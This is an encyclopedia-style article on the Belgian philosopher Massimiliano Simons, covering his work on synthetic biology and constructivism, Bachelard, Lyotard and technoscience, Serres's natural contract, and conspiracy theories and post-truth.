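# Massimiliano Simons, philosopher of science and technology

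## Education and doctorate at KU Leuven, to 2019

Massimiliano Simons is a philosopher of science and technology and an assistant professor at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. He writes about twentieth-century French philosophy of science, expertise, conspiracy theories, and new laboratory sciences such as synthetic biology. On his university staff page, he describes his main question as how emerging research fields change science's relations with society and technology.

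Simons studied at KU Leuven, a Dutch-language university in Belgium. According to his profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he took a master's degree in philosophy in 2014 and another in sociology in 2015. That year he began a doctorate at the university's Institute of Philosophy under Paul Cortois. The Research Foundation Flanders (FWO), a public body, funded it. He defended his thesis, "The Raven and the Trojan Horse: Constructing Nature in Synthetic Biology", in 2019.

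Simons's thesis was about synthetic biology and what it means for a debate in the philosophy of science. During the same years, he wrote separate articles on the French thinkers Bruno Latour and Michel Serres. His first article on conspiracy theories dates from 2017, and his book on Serres from 2022.

### Constructivism and historical epistemology

The debate concerns constructivism, the view that science produces the phenomena it studies rather than finding them ready-made. Constructivists of this kind emphasize the work that a result requires, and do not accuse scientists of inventing their results. Simons (2016) illustrates this point in *The End and Rebirth of Nature?* with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the technique that copies DNA for paternity tests and forensic identification.

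To produce a PCR result, technicians repeatedly heat DNA to almost 100°C and add an enzyme from another organism, the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus*, because it survives those temperatures. Either step might in principle distort the sample, but biologists have arranged the steps so well that nobody can seriously deny that the copied DNA matches the original. People then stop mentioning the arrangement, and a forensic expert can present the result as if the laboratory had simply read a suspect's DNA off the sample. The philosopher Isabelle Stengers calls a phenomenon a "reliable witness" when scientists have shaped it until it supports their claim and no rival can dismiss it as an artefact.

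Simons approaches these questions through historical epistemology, the French tradition that studies scientific knowledge through its history. Its main figures include Gaston Bachelard and Georges Canguilhem. In his 1955 book on the concept of the reflex, Canguilhem found that in 1850 the reflex no longer existed only in books. Physiologists had built apparatus around it and could use it to provoke new phenomena. For Canguilhem, this made the concept more scientific than its predecessor of 1800, although nobody had deduced it any better. In *The Janus Head of Bachelard’s phénoménotechnique*, Simons (2018) cites the case as evidence that the tradition was concerned with instruments as well as ideas.

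### A science that builds what it studies

Synthetic biologists design and build biological systems, or redesign existing ones, partly to understand life by making it. A well-known early product is the repressilator, a genetic clock that Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It consists of three genes in a ring, and each gene makes a protein that switches off the next. When the first protein is plentiful, the second gene switches off, which lets the third gene switch on, and its protein then switches off the first. The levels of the three proteins therefore rise and fall in turn.

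The review *Biological Oscillators in Nanonetworks* reports that the repressilator had an average period of 150 minutes in simulations and 160 ± 40 minutes in the laboratory, where at least 40% of the engineered cells oscillated. Biologists had modelled cellular timekeeping as a feedback loop since the early 1960s, but according to *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, a philosophical study of such models, they had no direct confirmation that a living cell could run such a loop until they built the repressilator. That result does not show whether any given natural clock works the same way.

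Circuits of this sort are one part of a divided field. In his 2016 paper Simons distinguishes four approaches:

- Bioengineers want standard genetic parts, known as BioBricks, that anyone can take from a shared registry and assemble like Lego.
- In synthetic genomics, researchers start from a living organism and strip out every gene it can do without, so as to reach a minimal genome on which to build.
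- Protocell researchers work in the other direction and try to make cell-like systems from non-living matter.
- A last group, under the name "unnatural biology", looks for alternative forms of life, for instance with genetic letters other than the usual four.

Researchers are still trying to build a cell from non-living matter, and the effort is still contested. Cockerill (2026), in *For The First Time, Scientists Say They've Built a Synthetic Cell*, reported that a University of Minnesota team had built a cell entirely from scratch and watched it complete a life cycle, including reproduction. Two weeks later, Saey (2026), in *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*, described these "SpudCells" as a step towards synthetic life but not yet synthetic life.

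Synthetic biologists say they bring engineering to biology, but they disagree on what engineering is. Drew Endy, who wrote one of the field's founding articles, wants to divide living systems into standard parts that engineers can recombine without interference. George Church prefers to set up artificial conditions and let natural selection produce the organism he wants, which leads some to ask whether he is still engineering. Simons contrasts the two in *Engineering biology?* (2020), a guest post for general readers. The full article on which the post is based, *The Diversity of Engineering in Synthetic Biology* (2020), distinguishes five meanings of "engineering": applied science, rational method, context-sensitive practice, cunning and design. Simons objects that people argue over whether synthetic biology is "real" engineering while each side assumes one narrow meaning.

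### The problem of the thesis

Constructivists had argued that the public image of science hides how its objects are constructed, and that philosophers had to uncover this. In Latour's account, Louis Pasteur had to intervene a great deal in his laboratory before microbes could appear as microbes, and textbooks later presented them as facts that had existed outside the laboratory all along. Synthetic biologists leave philosophers little to uncover, since they say openly that they are making their objects.

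Simons's paper "Synthetic Biology as Ready-Made Nature in the Making" centres on this contrast. In the abstract on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, he concludes that philosophers must revise constructivism and divide it into particular types. An outline of his PhD project, also on PhilArchive, begins with the general constructivist thesis and then turns to systems biology, Artificial Life and synthetic biology. He treats these fields as extreme cases because their researchers actively and explicitly produce biological phenomena.

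Constructivism needs more than one sense of "construction". Pasteur built the conditions under which microbes became visible, not the microbes themselves, whereas Elowitz and Leibler assembled the clock itself. Using the word for both obscures what is new about synthetic biology, but reserving it for the second means that the older claim about Pasteur, or about PCR, needs another name.

### Ecological humility and the engineering of life

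The 2016 paper discusses a related conflict between environmental philosophers, who say that humans are not the masters of nature they once thought they were, and synthetic biologists, who seem to say that humans can now become its masters for the first time. Simons asks whether anyone can accept both claims.

For the first claim he relies on Latour, who wrote of the "end of nature" in a different sense from authors who meant that humans are destroying the natural world, or that nature is only a social representation. Latour accepts an external reality, but one that consists of many things with behaviours of their own. Scientists compose the single, passive "nature" of the textbooks by simplifying this multitude, and sometimes the composition fails. For example, developers expected genetically modified organisms to behave as inert products, but met unforeseen biological and political consequences.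 Latour's larger example is climate change. Latour concludes that people must keep negotiating over such things in what he calls a "parliament of things", since no expert can define them once and for all.

Synthetic biology looks like the project that Latour thought was over, and its critics expect it to fail. Many biologists doubt that a cell divides into modules, because its parts depend on one another and on their surroundings. Antoine Danchin objects that his colleagues study the genome as if it were software and forget the cell that has to run it. Maureen O'Malley finds that practitioners mostly improvise. Simons considers it premature to conclude that the field is doomed because it contradicts Latour. He argues that one could just as well infer that Latour may be wrong because the field exists, though he finds that conclusion premature too.

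Critics say that synthetic biologists attribute properties to cells, such as modularity, that cells do not have. Simons's main argument is that this form of criticism would be a serious objection to an ordinary description of nature, but synthetic biologists can reply that they will build the missing property themselves. Some propose to write the context of each BioBrick into its standard, add evolution to computer models of the cell, or redesign the cell's environment. On this reading, the cell itself has become a laboratory in which researchers try to produce reliable witnesses.

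The later history of the repressilator is a small example of the same move. The original clock varied widely in strength and period, but researchers optimised its genes instead of giving up on it. According to *Light-driven synchronization of optogenetic clocks*, this made the clock much steadier but slower.

This reply makes the theory harder to test, because a mismatch with natural cells no longer counts against it and only a failure to build a cell can. Simons grants that success is uncertain. He also records the worry that a perfectly controllable cell might have lost whatever made cells worth working with. He does not pursue a further difficulty, which is that knowledge of a rebuilt cell applies first to that cell, and someone still has to show how far it holds for others.

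Simons then points out an inconsistency in Latour, who sometimes writes as if every established fact must eventually be disputed. Elsewhere Latour insists that discussion of a well-made fact should stop, citing the Paris sewers and smallpox vaccination as things that are no longer political. Simons sides with the second position. Synthetic biologists may therefore succeed in constructing a passive piece of nature, provided they don't claim that all of nature is passive and they accept that others can reopen the question later. The end of nature and its rebirth then describe different areas, so neither has to replace the other over time.

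This is a fairly modest defence against dismissing the engineering of life in advance. It leaves the question of which parts of life can be engineered to laboratory work.

### Bachelard's two ideas

Simons wrote the introduction *Gaston Bachelard and Contemporary Philosophy* (2019) with Rutgeerts, Cortois and one other colleague. It recounts that Bachelard (1884–1962) wrote more than twenty books on science, poetry, art and metaphysics. Bachelard held before Latour that scientists make their phenomena, and in the early 1930s he coined the word phenomenotechnique for the way modern science produces them with instruments and techniques. One of his later examples was technetium, an element that researchers first synthesised in 1937 and that, he held, did not exist in nature.

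Bachelard is equally known for the idea of an epistemological rupture. Simons distinguishes two senses. In the vertical sense, scientific knowledge breaks with everyday experience and imagination. In the horizontal sense, a science breaks with its own past, as physics did after Einstein's papers of 1905. The puzzle in the 2018 paper is that Serres, Latour and Stengers all share the constructive spirit of phenomenotechnique but attack Bachelard for the rupture. The question is whether they can keep phenomenotechnique without the rupture.

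Simons begins with how French readers came to know Bachelard. In the 1960s the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser turned the rupture into a "break" (*coupure*) that separated Marx's early, ideological writings from his mature, scientific ones. Althusser and his students made it a general test of what counts as science and left out the role of instruments. Simons argues that this version was the real target of the later critics. He notes that they use Althusser's word "break" and that Stengers explicitly describes how Althusser changed the idea. Serres had a more personal grievance, because the Althusserians condemned the molecular biology of his friend Jacques Monod as ideological.

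The case is persuasive for Stengers but less complete for Serres and Latour. In passages that Simons quotes, Serres mocks Bachelard's 1938 book, *La formation de l'esprit scientifique*, as a moral treatise, and Latour recalls feeling that everything in it was false. Althusser may have influenced how they read the book, but they also disliked the book itself.

Two models of science come out of this history. In the model of purification, scientists advance by removing opinion, myth or ideology, while in the model of proliferation they advance by adding instruments and connections. Latour and Steve Woolgar took the second view in *Laboratory Life*, where they used the word phenomenotechnique to describe how endocrinologists needed a network of equipment to establish that a certain hormone factor existed.

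Simons argues that Bachelard's two ideas, the break and phenomenotechnique, each contain both models, in different degrees. Treating phenomenotechnique only as a means to the break, a way for the mind to free itself from ordinary experience, would make Bachelard an idealist, which he explicitly refused to be. It would also ignore his account of chemistry, where to purify means to work on substances and learn how they respond. Treating the break as just one aspect of phenomenotechnique would overlook the "perpetual ruptures" that Bachelard described inside science, each of which reorganises what scientists already know.

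From this Simons draws a distinction between two uses of instruments. Technologies of negotiation make scientists sensitive to something they could not register before. Charles Keeling's long series of carbon dioxide measurements did this for the atmosphere; without it, nobody could begin to argue about what caused the rise in carbon dioxide. Technologies of control narrow a phenomenon down until scientists can use it to decide between theories. Examples are Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations, which tested Newton's theory of gravity against Einstein's, and the Meselson–Stahl experiment, which tested whether replicating DNA conserves the whole double helix, half of it or none.

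Scientists need both, and Simons thinks they have perhaps concentrated too much on control. He therefore reads Latour's parliament of things as a demand to improve purification rather than abandon it. This fits his 2016 position that synthetic biologists could treat their objects as passive as long as the discussion could be reopened.

### Biology outside the institutions

Simons also looked at do-it-yourself biology, which people practise in garages and community laboratories. He wrote about it with Winnie Poncelet, an engineer who, according to the community biology meeting Bio Summit, had started the community laboratory ReaGent in Ghent with friends. Many scholars saw the movement as a democratisation of science. For example, Meyer's *Domesticating and democratizing science* (2013) pointed to cheaper, adaptable equipment and to the ways amateurs work around universities and companies.

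Simons and Poncelet point out that many of these amateurs are trained scientists, some with doctorates. Wider access cannot explain why people who already had it would leave a laboratory to tinker in a basement. Simons and Poncelet attribute the move to a deep criticism of universities and the biotechnology industry. Drawing partly on Poncelet's laboratory experience, they add that older groups are becoming professional and often keep the anti-institutional stance as a selling point. In a later chapter, *‘Science Without Scientists’* (2021), Simons traces that stance to the computer hackers of the counterculture. The biologists he describes there do hope to open research to everyone, and they object to the institutions that house science.

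## Technoscience at Ghent and the book on Michel Serres, 2019–2022

From 2019 to 2022, Simons was a postdoctoral researcher at Ghent University under Maarten Van Dyck, again with FWO funding. He studied "technoscience", a term for research in which knowing is inseparable from making, though definitions vary. On his staff page, he describes the goal as finding out what philosophers and sociologists mean by the word, then comparing their ideas with fields such as synthetic biology and data science.

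### A word with two meanings

The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois popularised the word "technoscience" in the 1970s, and Latour, Don Ihde and Donna Haraway soon took it up. Historians and sociologists had already used it independently since the 1960s. In *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience*, Simons (2022) finds two claims behind these uses. Some authors hold that science has always depended on instruments and materials as well as on theories, and that "technoscience" is simply a better name for it. Others use the word to say that science has recently become something new. Some of this second group study how politics and society change along with science, while others study how researchers in a particular field have come to work differently.

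The two claims seem to conflict, because if all science was technoscience from the start, synthetic biology is nothing unusual. Yet Latour makes both, holding that science was always technoscience and that recent changes have made his way of studying it necessary.

The project description on researchportal.be, *The Ambiguity of Technoscience*, opens with the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which was awarded for work on directed evolution, a technique for letting natural selection shape proteins, rather than for a new theory or discovery. Simons planned to argue that older sciences and technosciences both shape the world by technical means, but that technosciences have a new "design approach". The term would name the difference his thesis had found between Pasteur's microbes and a genetic clock that biologists assembled.

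### The search for the minimal genome

Simons's main example is the search for the minimal genome, the smallest set of genes an organism can live with. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced the "first synthetic bacterial cell", nicknamed Synthia. Critics replied that the institute had synthesised only the genome and put it into an existing cell. Simons (2020) writes in *Minimal genomes, maximal assumptions*, a post for general readers, that this was not very surprising, because Venter was continuing a search that had begun in the 1950s. The full study, *Synthetic biology as a technoscience* (2021), follows that search through four episodes.

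The search for the simplest living thing began with Harold Morowitz during the Cold War. The Soviet Union led research into the origin of life and into how space travellers might recognise life elsewhere, and the United States began to fund its own biologists in response. Morowitz assumed that the simplest living thing would also be the original one, without anything evolution had added by accident, and he expected it to still be alive somewhere. He wrote to microbiologists around the world and searched reference works for words such as *parvulus*, Latin for "tiny".

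This led Morowitz to the mycoplasmas, a group of very small bacteria. When molecular biologists came to see DNA as the common basis of life in the 1960s, he began to look for the fewest genes instead of the smallest body, and mycoplasmas also had very few genes. But mycoplasmas are parasites, and their genomes indicated that they had lost most of their genes because their hosts made those genes unnecessary. A small genome may therefore result from a long history and need not resemble the first genome.

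In the 1990s biologists stopped looking for a minimal organism in nature and tried to work out the minimal genome in theory. In 1995 Mitsuhiro Itaya disabled a sample of genes, found what proportion the organism could not live without, and applied that proportion to the whole genome to estimate the size of the minimal one. This method does not show which genes outside the sample are essential.

Eugene Koonin and Arcady Mushegian could look for the genes themselves, because biologists had begun to sequence whole genomes. They compared organisms that had evolved separately and took the genes they still shared as the minimal set. But two organisms may do the same necessary job with different genes, in which case neither gene is counted and the set comes out too small. Two genes may also back each other up, so that each looks dispensable on its own although losing both is fatal. This is an even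 bigger problem for Itaya's method. Neither method determines which environment the genome is supposed to be minimal for.

Venter's group proposed "proof by synthesis". On this view, biologists can be sure that a genome is minimal only if they build it, put it into a cell and see whether the cell lives. The group's 2010 genome was a nearly unchanged mycoplasma genome, and the group removed more genes in later work. If the cell lives, its genes are enough under the test conditions, but a smaller set might also be enough. Even when no gene can be removed, a cell with quite different genes might survive with fewer.

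The purpose changed along with the method, from finding the simplest life on Earth to making the simplest cell that someone could build and use. Venter's group still hoped to learn what life requires, but it also wanted a "chassis", a simple and predictable cell into which engineers could load genes for making drugs or chemicals. Venter described a long-term plan for a "universal recipient cell" that would run any synthetic DNA.

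Simons finds the idea of a minimal genome ambiguous. It can mean the genes that any organism needs, or a set of genes that behaves reliably enough for biotechnology. In practice, researchers test their genomes in a laboratory, which they tend to treat as a neutral environment or as no environment at all. He offers two explanations. The researchers may misunderstand living things or describe their own practice badly, or the ambiguity may be part of the wider shift towards technoscience. In the post he leans towards the second explanation, and suggests that the naivety may be productive because it lets one project promise both fundamental knowledge and useful products.

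The second diagnosis explains why the ambiguity persists but does not excuse it. A biologist who tests genes in one growth medium and then calls them essential to all life has made a mistake, even if it is a productive one.

A companion article, *Dreaming of a Universal Biology* (2021), deals with synthetic biology and the origin of life. There too, the question shifts from what happened to what is possible. Simons recounts Stephen Mann's proposal to study how non-living matter in general can become lifelike, even if nobody ever finds out how this happened on the early Earth.

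### Which kind of design?

If a design approach sets technosciences apart, the meaning of "design" matters a good deal. In his 2020 work on the five meanings of engineering, Simons gives some of its history. Around the Second World War, projects such as the Manhattan Project required more complex technology, and engineering schools taught more theory. By the 1980s engineers were complaining that practical skill had suffered, and the schools brought it back as design courses. They never agreed on what these courses should teach. Herbert Simon believed design could become a formal method, while Donald Schön and Henry Petroski thought students could learn it only in practice or case by case.

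Synthetic biologists have inherited the disagreement. Endy wants a formal method, whereas Church uses directed evolution, the technique that opens the Ghent project description. A definition of "design" broad enough to cover both also covers plant breeding, which is much older than any technoscience.

### Lyotard as a philosopher of technology

Jean-François Lyotard is best known for defining the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives", the large stories, such as human emancipation, that once justified science. Simons argues that most of Lyotard's *La condition postmoderne* (1979) is about what replaced these stories. Lyotard called it performativity, the requirement that knowledge produce results and make the system it belongs to more efficient. Under this rule, a university tries to produce ever more articles and doctorates without having to justify the increase. Laboratories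 also become so expensive that, as Lyotard put it, "whoever is wealthiest has the best chance of being right".

Commentators usually read this as a criticism of capitalism. Simons thinks Lyotard saw capitalism as only the latest effect of performativity, not its cause. In his later writings, Lyotard described a blind process in which energy takes on increasingly complex forms, from the first stars to human beings. If the process continues after the sun dies, it will have to do so without the human body.

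This gives Simons a way to reconcile the two meanings of technoscience. Performativity was always present, but the metanarratives restrained it, and recent fields show it in a more extreme form because those stories have lost their influence. The solution is neat, but it relies mostly on its historical half. The decline of the metanarratives might explain why science changed in the late twentieth century, whereas a process as old as the universe cannot. One can accept the historical half without the cosmology.

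Simons looks for two signs of technoscience in Lyotard's sense: researchers judge knowledge mainly by what they can do with it, and they no longer take the human body, or earthly life more broadly, as their point of reference. He finds both in synthetic biology. In data science his example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, far too fast for human reactions to matter. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has described how the speed of light has become a practical limit on such trading. Following Louise Amoore, Simons argues that events such as the "Flash Crash" of 2010, often described as impossible to foresee, result from the way algorithms normally work, which is to reduce an uncertain future to one probable outcome.

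The trading example fits the second sign well, but it shows a technology in use more than it shows how data scientists do research. A later article on Lyotard, *System failure* (2025), argues that historical events have exposed large fault lines in the technological system, while much of what Lyotard wrote about technology's growing influence has proved right.

### "Playing God"

Venter's synthetic genome also revived the old accusation of playing God. Many newspapers made it, and the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, had already announced that "For the first time, God has competition." In *Playing God* (2022), Simons argues that philosophers tend to dismiss such remarks with an objection that misses the point. This objection, which he calls ontological, is that there may be no God whose place a scientist could take, and no sharp line between nature and human activity to cross.

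One existing reply is that the phrase does not require God to exist. It may only mean that a technology would be safe in the hands of an all-knowing being, which humans are not. Simons has some sympathy for this reply, but he notes that more knowledge would then remove the problem, and nobody can say how much would be enough.

Simons himself reads the accusation as being about questions that knowledge cannot answer but that a society still has to settle. Dying is gradual, for example, but the law and the undertaker need a person to be either dead or alive. Who counts as a person is another such question. Societies settle these questions through what he calls symbolic distinctions. These are conventions, but they work best when people do not see them as conventions, and religion has often given them authority. To accuse Venter of playing God, as even an atheist can, is to say that he has disturbed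 the distinction between life and non-life and has no authority to draw a new one.

This rests on a view of morality that Simons takes from the KU Leuven philosopher Arnold Burms. Burms denies that people derive their moral judgements from clear principles such as avoiding pain. For example, they bury the dead with respect even though the dead feel nothing, and even when no relatives are left to care. If people reason from symbolic distinctions in this way, arguments alone will rarely change those distinctions. Simons compares such a change to a religious conversion, or to coming to see that a painting is beautiful. He advises synthetic biologists to avoid slogans such as "Creation 2.0" and to present their work as a continuation of older practices. He also thinks supporters of a new technology should create images that can compete with Frankenstein.

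A critic could answer that even when a boundary is gradual, some places to draw the line are better than others. Facts about the brain are relevant to when to declare someone dead, even if they do not settle the matter. A critic could also say that Simons explains why people are uneasy but does not show that their unease is a reason to stop. People once defended a distinction between persons and things that classed slaves as things, and they were wrong. Simons can accept much of this. He does not consider the argument decisive, and he allows people to criticise one distinction by appealing to another.

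His advice is harder to defend. If the supporters of a technology should win people over with stories and role models, the public needs some way to tell a good conversion from successful advertising. Simons allows that an argument may sometimes convert people, but he offers no test for whether their new view is better.

### Serres and the quasi-object

In these years Simons also wrote historical papers, listed on PhilPeople, about the philosophy of experimentation, Raymond Aron's philosophy of history and, with Fons Dewulf, the political projects of Louis Rougier. His longest historical work was the book *Michel Serres and French Philosophy of Science* (2022), which places Serres between Bachelard, Canguilhem and Althusser on one side and Latour and Stengers on the other. The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger called it "brilliant" in an endorsement for the book.

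Serres (1930–2019) has a reputation for having broken with Bachelard. Radical Philosophy's *Michel Serres, 1930–2019* describes an early announcement of his "divergence from French epistemology". Simons partly corrects this picture in a 2019 article. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Serres still presented himself as Bachelard's follower in the *Hermès* books of 1969 to 1980. He called for a "new new scientific spirit", adding the second "new" to update Bachelard's phrase for more recent science. This is compatible with the mockery of Bachelard that Simons had quoted in his earlier paper, since Serres could continue Bachelard's project and still dislike his moralising.

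The book is organised around the quasi-object, Serres's term for a thing that creates relations between people as it circulates among them. The usual example is the ball in a game. Players are attackers or defenders only because of where the ball is, and one pass changes everybody's role.

Objects can also stabilize relations. Serres contrasted human societies with a band of baboons, whose social order can change from one minute to the next because the animals have only each other to rely on. Humans also have objects, which slow such changes. Simons (2024), in *Symbiosis as a Natural Contract*, gives the example of voting. A ballot paper carries the assumption that voters can express their real interests by marking it. Voters can reject this assumption by staying at home, but they seldom do, because it is built into the whole procedure.

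Latour developed the idea further. He answered the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" by arguing that a person with a gun is a new combination that can do things neither could do alone. He also argued that modern institutions sort the world into objects for science and subjects for politics, and that mixed cases such as the climate have become too numerous for either science or politics to handle.

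### The parliament of things and the natural contract

This is the background to Latour's "parliament of things", the subject of a 2017 article by Simons. According to the article's abstract on PhilArchive, Latour and Stengers use the word "Anthropocene", the name for an age in which humans alter the whole planet, to continue their earlier work on the parliament of things, rather than in its most common sense. Simons adds that their work, which most readers take as sociology or philosophy of science, is also a philosophy of technology. This follows from the idea of the quasi-object, because if things create and stabilise relations between people, a theory of politics has to include technology.

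Serres had made a similar proposal, the natural contract. He thought the social contract left nature out and so exposed it to exploitation. According to Webb (2024), in *de-escalation, reserve and invention*, Serres wanted to give nature rights and a transnational institution to speak for Water, Air, Fire, Earth and Life. The philosopher Luc Ferry mocked the idea as "Hello Mother Nature, let's be friends". Steven Vogel objected that Latour's parliament would consist of ventriloquists, because humans would do all the talking.

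Simons replies to both in his 2024 article. He aims only to show that a natural contract is conceivable, and does not argue that one is desirable or explain how to set one up.

He first points out that humans need spokespersons in politics too. No citizen has ever seen the original social contract, and it is far from obvious how a member of parliament expresses what a voter wants. Critics may answer that one can at least ask the voter, but Simons thinks this assumes that interests exist beforehand and the representative passes them on. He prefers Michael Saward's account, in which representation is a claim that others can dispute. Someone presents a representative as standing for certain interests, and the people concerned accept this, vote for somebody else or revolt. Climate scientists can make such a claim about nature by offering their science as an account of climate change, and nature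 can respond through what happens next, though not in words.

Simons uses Serres's word "symbiosis" to consider what it would mean for nature to agree to a contract. Serres meant relations that benefit both partners, or benefit one without harming the other; he excluded parasitism, which biologists also count as symbiosis. The partners need not benefit equally. A clownfish gains more from the sea anemone that shelters it than the anemone gains from the fish. Together the partners may be able to do new things, as when fungi help plants live in poor soil, and they may come to depend on each other for survival. Symbiosis can also stop being worthwhile. Soybeans, for example, may have no use for nitrogen-fixing bacteria in soil that already contains enough nitrogen. A natural contract would likewise have to remain open to renegotiation.

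The most important feature for Simons is what Stengers calls reciprocal capture. For example, a wasp visits an orchid that resembles a wasp and carries away the orchid's pollen. Each plays a part in the other's life for entirely different reasons, and they share no understanding of what they are doing. Simons concludes that people do not need to share values with nature to reach an agreement with it, where "agreement" means only that there are no significant counterclaims.

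This answers the complaint that nature has no opinions, but Vogel's worry returns in another form, because a human still has to decide whether a failed harvest is an objection from nature or just bad weather. Extinction raises another problem, because an extinct species makes no further counterclaims, and their absence should not count as consent. Simons answers that a suppressed counterclaim will show up somewhere else, as it has with climate change. That is plausible for the climate but less so for a rare beetle. He also defines a contract as a legally enforceable agreement between represented parties, but he reinterprets only agreement and representation and does not discuss enforcement.

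Other readers of Serres avoid some of these problems by taking the contract less literally. *The contract and the parasite* treats it as a new way of imagining society, more fundamental than any proposal for a different legal or political system. In *The natural contract*, Watkin uses Serres's account of writing, in which nature itself writes, to answer the objection that nature cannot speak.

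## Conspiracy theories, post-truth and expertise, 2017–2024

Simons began writing about conspiracy theories as a doctoral student at Leuven and continued at Ghent and Maastricht, mostly in Dutch. He wants to know why people distrust universities, newspapers and governments, and why scholars find this distrust so interesting. He starts from a common definition, on which a conspiracy theory explains an important event as the result of deliberate, secret deception.

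### More than a failed hypothesis

Most philosophers treat a conspiracy theory as a failed scientific hypothesis. Simons (2017) objects to this approach in *Naar een emancipatie van de complottheorie* ("Towards an emancipation of the conspiracy theory"). His main Flemish opponents are Johan Braeckman and Maarten Boudry, who wrote a handbook of critical thinking and trace conspiracy theories to selective perception and cognitive illusions. Karl Popper had argued much earlier that conspiracy theorists overlook how seldom conspiracies succeed in a complex society. Brian Keeley added that conspiracy theorists rely on "errant data", details that the official account leaves unexplained, such as the collapse of 7 World Trade Center on 11 September 2001.

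Simons thinks it fairly evident that conspiracy theories are mistaken about reality. But he objects that philosophers who stop there tell us only that a conspiracy theory is not good science, without explaining what it is or why so many people want one. Braeckman and Boudry discuss films about the 2001 attacks whose makers misleadingly edited their footage. Simons asks why the filmmakers broke the rules of evidence so deliberately if they were trying to find out what happened. One possible answer is that they had already made up their minds and wanted to persuade others, which would be dishonest but would not mean that they were indifferent to the truth.

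He also cites psychological research in which people who accepted one conspiracy theory tended to accept others, even contradictory ones. For example, those more inclined to think that Princess Diana was murdered were also more inclined to think that she was still alive. Simons infers that the truth of such claims is not what matters most to believers. The correlation does not establish this, because it can arise when many participants reject both stories, and someone who distrusts the official account may find each alternative possible without believing both.

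Sociologists have come closer to what Simons is looking for. Jaron Harambam and Stef Aupers interviewed Dutch conspiracy theorists, who accused scientists of ruling out ideas in advance, depending on their funders and claiming a monopoly on truth. The interviewees saw themselves as correcting science, not opposing it. Aupers connects such views with modern uncertainty, in which people face contradictory information and opaque institutions, and no longer share a world view that gives events meaning.

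Simons builds on this loss of meaning by drawing on Arnold Burms, whose view of morality he later used in "Playing God", and on Herman De Dijn. Burms and De Dijn hold that people have an interest in meaning that cannot be reduced to their interest in knowing or controlling the world. A child wants one particular teddy bear and is inconsolable without it. Adults hesitate to tear up a photograph of someone they love, although they do not think it would hurt that person. In such cases, people care about contact with the real thing. Burms compares this with Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which a name refers to someone through a chain of use that goes back to the original naming, whether or not any description fits.

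Simons thinks conspiracy theorists fear that what they care about is fake, or that others are secretly not taking them seriously. They therefore trust no intermediary and build a world from connections they have made themselves. Simons sees this as a problematic form of an ordinary human wish. His account plausibly describes people who spend years on their own "research", but he offers no interviews or surveys that test it against other explanations. He also leaves open how widely it applies, since creationism and homeopathy seem to him more concerned with knowledge.

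### Does this leave the falsity alone?

Explaining why a false belief attracts people need not give anyone a reason to reject it. Simons faces a version of this objection because he relies on the sociology of Aupers, who follows David Bloor's "symmetry principle". The principle requires sociologists to explain true and false theories by the same kinds of causes. Critics object that reality then plays no special part in the success of science. Simons accepts that scientific theories must differ from conspiracy theories, and he takes the distinction from Latour and Stengers.

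The difference lies in what Stengers calls reliable witnesses, which can be people or things. Geologists, soil samples and radiometric dating all support the claim that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old. Conspiracy theorists recruit witnesses too, but theirs are few and easily turned against the theory. The collapse of 7 World Trade Center no longer supports a plot once someone points out the damage from falling debris. Anyone who denies the Moon landings has to dismiss the astronauts, the footage, the rocket designs and the Moon rocks. Latour called this position "relative relativism", the view that people build all theories from the same sort of material but build some far better.

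This answers the objection, and the Moon rocks are a good example. The answer is less secure where Simons summarises Latour as holding that a theory is true as long as, and in so far as, its network holds, because a well-organised deception can hold for years. Volkswagen deceived the public about its diesel engines until 2015, and the engines were just as dirty before the fraud came out as after. Latour could reply that the exhaust gases had never really been part of Volkswagen's network. But then what was true depends on the gases, however strong the company's network was at the time.

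Simons ends with two criticisms of conspiracy theorists. Following Stengers, he says that good scientists take risks by letting the things they study change their questions. Chemists, for example, gave up the search for an ultimate hidden substance and began to study how substances interact. Conspiracy theorists, by contrast, arrange their witnesses to always confirm what they have already decided. His second criticism draws on Burms and De Dijn, who hold that meaning is fragile by nature. A parent who tries to ground love for a child in genetics gains only an illusion of security, and conspiracy theorists make a similar mistake when they seek scientific certainty for what gives their lives meaning. This second criticism may be right, but it would apply equally to someone whose theory was true.

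Other scholars emphasise the dangers. Van Prooijen (2023), in *Complottheorieën als vermoeden van een onrechtvaardige overheid*, argues that conspiracy thinking has little to do with critical thinking and can harm society by encouraging choices that go against scientific findings. Simons accepts that such beliefs have real effects, citing the South African government's former denial of AIDS, but doubts that refutation does much to stop them. The two sides partly agree, since Boudry, in *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?*, also holds that belief in a secret plot is not irrational in itself, given cases such as Watergate and the murder of Julius Caesar.

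### Who is to blame for post-truth?

Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year for 2016, when many commentators blamed the Brexit vote and the rise of Donald Trump on a public that no longer cared about facts. Simons (2020), in *De nieuwe poortwachters van de waarheid* ("The new gatekeepers of truth"), compares this reaction to an alarm in the Rhineland in 1842. Local politicians worried that people were stealing wood from the forests, apparently because their morals had declined. A young journalist, Karl Marx, replied that people were taking no more wood than before. Wood had become more valuable, so the authorities had begun to enforce property law against an old customary right to gather it. Simons suspects that people who complain about post-truth are also mistaking a social and economic change for a moral one.

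Simons questions the idea that we have entered a post-truth era. Some say that people now believe whatever suits them, but psychologists have been describing that tendency for decades. Others say that politicians no longer care whether their statements are true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", but a party that calls itself "a party of the people" has always spoken this way. There is also no agreement on when the new era began, and Steve Tesich was already using the word "post-truth" in 1992. Simons adds that producing doubt would hardly be a booming business if the difference between true and false no longer mattered.

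Simons has little faith in fact checking as a remedy, because political opponents often disagree about a larger story in which the facts are embedded, and such a story is hard to falsify. Fact checking also treats the problem as one of lazy readers and opportunistic politicians, and leaves the ownership of social media out of the discussion.

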